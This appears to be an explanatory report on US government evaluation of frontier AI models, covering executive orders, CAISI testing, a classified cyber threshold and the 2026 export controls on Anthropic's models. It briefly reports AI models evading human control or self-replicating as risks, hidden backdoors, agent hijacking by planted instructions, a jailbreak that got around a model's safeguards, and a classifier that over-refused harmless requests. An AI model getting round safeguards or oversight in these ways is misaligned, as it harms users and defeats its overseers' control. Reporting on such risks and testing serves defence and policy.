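# How governments use executive action to evaluate AI risks and AI's effects on jobs

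## What is evaluation by executive action, and how did it begin?

Governments evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to find out whether the most capable models could cause serious harm and how the technology affects people's jobs. In the United States, Britain and China, presidents, ministers and officials do most of this work by executive action, which means using powers the government already holds, without passing a new law. Executive action can be an order, a new agency unit, a task force or an agreement with companies. In the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same, and the AI Economics Institute (AIEI) studies AI's effects on the economy and employment.

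The American effort grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Some of the work stopped, while some continued under other names.

### Dangerous models and changing jobs

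A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. Officials worry that such a model could help people attack computer systems or build weapons, and that it could slip out of its operators' control. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) put these worries into a legal definition, that of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

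- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model with the underlying ability counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Testers look for such abilities by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful or unexpected behaviour out of a model. Red-teaming a model before the public can use it is a pre-release evaluation.

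Evaluating AI's effects on workers requires different evidence. Governments want to know about displacement, meaning the loss of a job because AI has taken over the work, and about hiring and wages. A firm can shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, so a count of layoffs would miss part of the effect. Economists often begin with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist, but exposure does not measure job losses.

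To evaluate a model's dangers, a government needs the developer to share the model or the results of its own tests, so access is the main obstacle. Statistical agencies already collect much of the data needed to measure AI's effects on jobs, but they lack a way to separate those effects from everything else that changes employment, and an executive order can't provide one.

### What an executive can do without a new law

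*The White House Chapter*, by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, lists federal grants and contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers among the tools a president can apply to AI under existing law. A president can also give agencies instructions, set up new units and ask companies for promises. These tools differ in whom they bind.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Where it stops | Who can undo it |
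|---|---|---|---|
| Directing agencies by order | Departments that answer to the president | Companies | The next president, by signing another order |
| Creating a unit inside a department | The unit's own staff | The unit sees a company's model only if the company agrees | The head of the department, or Congress through the budget |
| Using an old law | Any company within that law's reach | The purposes Congress wrote into the law | The president, a court, or Congress by changing the law |
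| Buying power | Firms that want federal contracts or grants | Firms that do not sell to the government | The president or the agencies that write the contract terms |
| Convening companies | No one, in law | Any company that declines to sign | Any company that leaves |

Executive orders do not reach all parts of government equally. Biden's order excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency", so it only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, to consider using its powers on AI. Executive orders are also limited by money, and usually include a clause making them subject to the funds Congress has approved. Both of the Trump orders that dismantled Biden's have one.

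Of the five, only an old law can compel a company that wants nothing from the government, and old laws come with conditions. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to give the president powers over industry for national defence, so an official who uses it on AI has to connect the demand to defence. The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only after declaring a national emergency, and he has to report to Congress when he does. Biden reported on the day he signed the order, in a letter that Congress printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023). A company that thinks officials have gone beyond what such a law allows can take them to court.

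Convening is the quickest route but the weakest, because the commitments it produces carry no penalty of their own. In 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris obtained voluntary AI commitments from 15 American companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

### Executive Order 14110

Before Biden's order, Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, in 2019 and 2020, on American leadership in AI and on the government's own use of it. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reviewed their implementation in 2022 and found it "weak and inconsistent", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Biden's order was much larger. The same group counted 150 separate requirements in it, many with deadlines of 90, 180 or 270 days. It was also the order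 that covered both dangerous AI models and threats to jobs.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to. Each company had to report its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how it guarded those weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could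 copy itself and spread.

The reporting section required a company to hand over the results of tests it had run. It did not require the company to run tests, let officials examine the model themselves, or wait for approval before release.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger until Commerce wrote a better definition. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had fast enough links and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations, though real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.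 Computing power is a practical measure because a company knows the figure in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger because it measures the work that went into a model and is only weak evidence of what the model can do.

Biden used the emergency powers for a narrower purpose. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train very large models. The department published a draft in January 2024.

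It is hard to establish how much the reporting duty achieved. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on 26 January 2024 that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies each time they trained a new large language model, and to collect their safety data. Three days later the White House counted the duty as fulfilled, and Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) described it as a way to oblige developers to share information "absent binding law". But Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker still listed the duty as "in progress" in its last assessment, from mid-2024, because Commerce had not said which companies had to report and because companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were pushing back.

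NIST had 270 days to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) and on developing such systems securely. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, write guidelines for red-teaming, and help make testing environments available. The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, had to build tools for judging whether a model's output could create nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and report to the president.

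On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to help carry it out. Because the department itself created the institute, revoking the order did not automatically abolish it.

By the end of April 2024, NIST had published drafts of its main guidance documents, and nine agencies had assessed AI risks across all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024). In July the White House said that all the 270-day tasks were complete. The results were mostly documents and plans that told developers how to test, and no company had to follow them.

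The order gave the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The council published its main finding early, in the annual Economic Report of the President, which Axios covered on 21 March 2024 in *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden*. The council explained its method more fully that July in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

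The council started with O\*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important each of 41 general work activities is to each occupation. Following earlier research by Kochhar, published by the Pew Research Center, the council picked the 16 activities where AI seemed most usable. It then scored each occupation by how much more those 16 matter to it than the other 25 do. Occupations in the top quarter on this score counted as highly exposed.

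The council then split the exposed group using a second O\*NET question, about how difficult or complex an activity has to be for the job. It reasoned that where the required level is high, replacing the person outright would be costly, so an employer would more probably use AI to help them. Where the level is low, replacement would probably be cheaper, so the council called exposed occupations with low requirements "potentially AI-vulnerable."

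The council found 20% of American employment in highly exposed occupations. About half of those workers, or 10% of the whole workforce, were also in the vulnerable group, according to Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*. Architecture and engineering was the most exposed group, with 90% of its workers highly exposed, but only 4% counted as vulnerable. Vulnerable workers were concentrated in office and administrative support and in transportation. Among exposed occupations, proofreaders and bookkeeping clerks had low requirements, while electrical engineers and airline pilots had high ones. Exposure was most common in the lower-middle part of the earnings scale, and the council warned that income inequality could grow if AI replaced people there while helping better-paid workers.

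The 20% figure depends on where the council set its threshold. It chose the 75th percentile of occupations, so a quarter of occupations would have landed above it whatever AI could do. The council also noted that the scores rise smoothly, with no natural break. The broad pattern of who is exposed held when the council tried other reasonable thresholds, and its scores agreed closely with Kochhar's (a correlation of 0.95), so the ranking of occupations is more reliable than the percentage.

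Occupations in the vulnerable group were already growing more slowly than exposed occupations with high requirements, and the pattern of job changes suggested that demand for the vulnerable occupations was falling. But the council could not separate AI's influence from that of earlier computers, which had affected many of the same jobs. The council also said that its scores cannot show when any effect will arrive, and cannot predict total employment because they leave out new kinds of work. It cited an estimate that roughly 60% of work today is in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

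**The review of help for displaced workers.** While the economists were to study the technology, the Secretary of Labor had the same 180 days to tell the president how well federal agencies could support people who lose their jobs to AI or other new technology. The report had to examine at least unemployment insurance and the training programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. It also had to set out ways to strengthen support, including possible legislation, so this was one of the places where Biden used an order to prepare for action by Congress.

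On 29 April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every 180-day task, which included the displaced-worker review. The announcement's summary of work for employees covers the Labor Department's principles for employers and its guidance on wage and discrimination law, but does not mention the review or any findings from it. The order required the department to send the report to the president but did not require it to publish anything.

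That gap was fairly typical. Of 21 requirements that the White House claimed were complete at 90 days, Stanford HAI could confirm 11 from public evidence. At 180 days, it could confirm 49 of 69. The public had only the administration's word for the other 20, but they may well have been finished, since outsiders cannot see a report that goes only to the president.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

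Trump revoked Biden's order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda on subjects including climate and immigration. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

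The instruction that Commerce demand reports from developers ended with the order. The Defense Production Act remained law, so the government lost the will and direction to require reports more than the legal power to do so. The older national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden had used as a basis for his cloud rules, also stayed in force, as Trump confirmed to Congress in March 2025. The end of the order could not undo what agencies had already published, and the economists' report is now in an archive of Biden's White House website.

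On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a changed brief. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented this as a break, saying that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But CAISI's duties seem closer to a continuation of the institute's work. The Commerce Department kept it inside NIST and assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described CAISI as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

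CAISI's work stayed mostly the same, but two things changed. First, it gained the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, especially those of adversaries, including searching for hidden backdoors, and of guarding American companies against what Commerce regards as burdensome regulation abroad. Second, the list of dangers became shorter. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He left out models that evade human control, which Biden's order had listed alongside those risks.

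The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticises Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" but still recommends a good deal of evaluation. It says CAISI should test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI should also examine Chinese models for security flaws and censorship. Loss of control reappears as a research topic in a proposed programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to understand and control AI systems. The plan also proposes that the government contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

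On jobs, the Trump administration's plan goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because it proposes continuous study rather than reports with a deadline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis would use data they already collect to track AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages, and a research hub at the Labor Department would bring the work together.

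The plan has no equivalent of the reporting duty, so developers can decline to work with CAISI. The law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its findings could prompt other agencies to regulate. The plan is also only a set of recommendations. Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed its section on frontier models in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan was released, but wrote that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed.

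### The main American steps, 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- **26 January 2024:** Raimondo says Commerce is using the Defense Production Act to survey AI developers.
- **21 March 2024:** The Council of Economic Advisers classes 10% of US workers as potentially vulnerable to AI.
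- **29 April 2024:** The White House reports all 180-day tasks complete.
- **26 July 2024:** The White House reports all 270-day tasks complete, and Apple joins the voluntary commitments.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which starts a review of the work done under Biden's order.
- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
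- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 introduces the "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement.
- **4 October 2026:** The White House announces the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group; "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.
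- **Early December 2026:** Several deadlines for the companies and the task force are still ahead.

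## How does the United States test AI models before release?

The United States government tests an AI model before release only if the developer agrees. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies, as its predecessor did. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a classified process for models with unusual hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, sets the threshold for which models qualify. Neither process lets officials stop a release. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used its long-standing export control powers, and Anthropic had to take its two newest models offline.

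### The draft that Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software first. Officials were already considering government tests before release, and an early draft order would have made them mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

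Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). That draft asked for access to models up to 90 days before release, while the version he later signed asks for up to 30.

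The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Most of the order's instructions are about defending computer networks, and only one section deals with testing models.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry out Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). They were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The three officials had to consult White House advisers and, through the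 director of NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI.

The officials' first task was to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. The officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

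The executive order is unclear about who decides. Officials must "determine the threshold", and "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold but leaves the decision about each model to "the Federal Government" as a whole. In Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, AI policy specialist Merve Hickok interpreted the order as giving the director the final say on each model too. That is probably how it works in practice, because once the director has set the threshold, a model's score largely determines the decision.

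The officials' second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company that takes part can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
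3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be consistent with the order's wording.

Trump did not name the partners. Under the order, their purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute repairs. Early access is therefore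 useful even if the NSA never objects to a model, because defenders can use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

The section provides for no further action if a model's test results are alarming. Officials cannot extend the 30 days or delay the release, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House has said that it is not overseeing all new models, which is consistent with the text, because a model does not enter the process if it is below the threshold or its developer chooses not to take part. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not qualify. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had covered both dangers, and CAISI's own brief includes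 biosecurity.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed it with company staff the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the review, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among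 the companies with access to the details.

Trump's order required the agencies to classify the benchmarking process. The White House chose to keep the framework secret too, though the order did not require it. As a result, outsiders do not know what a company has to hand over, which tests the agencies run, or what they tell the company afterwards.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the start of September that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (10 September). His remark does not establish whether Astra counted as a covered frontier model or what the reviewers found. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or disclose that a review took place, so other models may have been reviewed without outsiders knowing.

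On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, and the White House had given no release date. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for its publication, as had the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in a letter to the White House. Tim Harper, the center's election specialist, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

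Another objection is that the review is unfair to some developers. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has not seen. The order gives the government access to a model first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. This sequence also suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights can wait before doing so, but afterwards it has no control over who uses the model.

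### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's testing predates the order and is separate from it. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. At the end of June, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

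For example, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government partners early access to any model that pushes the frontier forward in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. Government staff can then work with Anthropic's engineers to measure what the model can do and try to break its safeguards before broad release.

According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement, and a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

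The new order made CAISI's position less certain. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. Any pause was short or did not cover foreign models, because CAISI published a long evaluation of a Chinese model on 8 July.

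### One evaluation in detail: GLM-5.2

The model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. CAISI did not need permission to test it, but could only begin after the release. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that they had set up the model properly.

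They compared it with three American models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and with China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, because these filters, which block dangerous requests in the public versions, would have hidden what the models can do. An outsider with an ordinary account could not repeat those tests of the American models.

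The table gives seven of the nine benchmarks. Each score is a percentage, and higher means more capable.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
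| PortBench | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad-level science questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

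ExploitBench shows how such a test works. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target machine. The score is the share of markers reached across all 41 flaws.

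All five models scored close to the maximum on the mathematics test. The differences were larger in hacking and programming, where Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and nearly twice as high on PortBench.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks, so models that took somewhat different tests can share one scale. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would have about a 91% chance.

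By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it roughly six months behind American models. In hacking, it was roughly four months behind, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had written itself and that could not have been in any model's training data. CAISI's results had also differed from the developer's in the spring, with DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, using some unpublished tests, put it about eight months behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data may contain the answers, so keeping some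 questions private makes the results more reliable.

CAISI also tested how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It resisted all 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document for the agent to follow. The model could be easier to misuse than these results suggest, because anyone who has its weights can remove its refusals.

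Later in July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, but noted that their network had no defenders watching it and that they had deliberately built an attack route into it. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so a difference of two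 or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

All three of these evaluations cover Chinese models that their developers had already released, and include American models only for comparison. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so such results can be published when the company agrees.

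### Who can check the threshold?

Hickok objected to Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, arguing that classifying the benchmark prevents the public, Congress and experts without security clearance from checking the threshold. Nobody outside the process could tell if the NSA set the threshold so high that it missed dangerous models, or changed it for a particular company. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but Trump did not require the agencies to give any.

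The order does not give a reason for the secrecy, though there are good ones. A public hacking test would show foreign governments which abilities most worry the NSA, and if the tasks drew on unrepaired flaws, publishing them would reveal those flaws to attackers. Another problem is that CAISI met with DeepSeek and Z.ai. A developer who knows the questions can prepare a model for them, and one who wants to avoid review could train a model to score just under a published threshold.

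These are strong reasons to hide the questions, and fairly strong reasons to hide the exact score that triggers a review. They are much weaker reasons to hide what kinds of ability the agencies measure, how a review proceeds and how many models have had one. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private but publishes what the benchmark measures, its scoring method and each model's results, so outside experts can judge whether the test is sensible even though they cannot rerun it. The NSA could describe its benchmark in the same way without releasing any tasks.

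Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that giving officials a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over the use of its AI in warfare, and the company had sued.

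### Staff and consent

Experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised doubts about whether the agencies have the staff for this work and about relying on volunteers. Anthropic's offer to lend technical staff and supply computing power for government tests gives some support to the first doubt. This help probably improves the tests, but it also means that the government partly depends on Anthropic to test Anthropic's products.

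It is harder to judge how far companies take part by choice. Meta still had no agreement with CAISI at the end of June, so a large developer could stay out for a time. But that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. The Commerce Department had very recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so OpenAI may have felt pressure to comply. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". Altman thought extensive safety testing reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

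### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute and private firms helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

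On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that cited national security and ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Export rules can apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

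The letter gave no details of the concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner had told the government about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards and reach Mythos-level abilities, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

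Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It ran the same tests on weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The finding comes from the company with the most to lose, but the government published no technical case against it.

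The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Access returned on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

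Anthropic also accepted conditions. It agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", in Lutnick's words to the company. That last promise covers much of what the June order asks developers to offer voluntarily, and Anthropic made it while its best public model was offline. It might well have promised something similar anyway, since it had worked with the government on such testing for nearly two years.

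Trump's ban on mandatory licensing did not prevent any of this, because it applies only to its own section of the order. The order also did not change the Commerce Department's export powers, which come from Congress. Anthropic had taken part in tests before release, but it still lost its product three days after the launch.

Anthropic wanted officials to have the power to block dangerous models through a process set out in law, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's letter offered less certainty because he reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The Commerce Department could therefore bring the controls back the same way it imposed them, with a letter that takes effect at once.

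## What did six AI companies promise the White House, and what must the task force report?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their frontier models, check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors and have a committee of board members oversee the results. The Accord is one page long and has no legal force. Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to report to him on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies and the task force agreed on their first deadlines on 3 December, the earliest of which is 31 December 2026.

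### From a proposed regulator to a voluntary pledge

After the June dispute over Anthropic's models, AI companies complained that the government was acting case by case. In July officials were considering a more predictable arrangement, in which an independent regulator would vet AI models. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The regulator would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. AI companies and Wall Street firms would have helped set the safety standards.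 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal the same week, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it.

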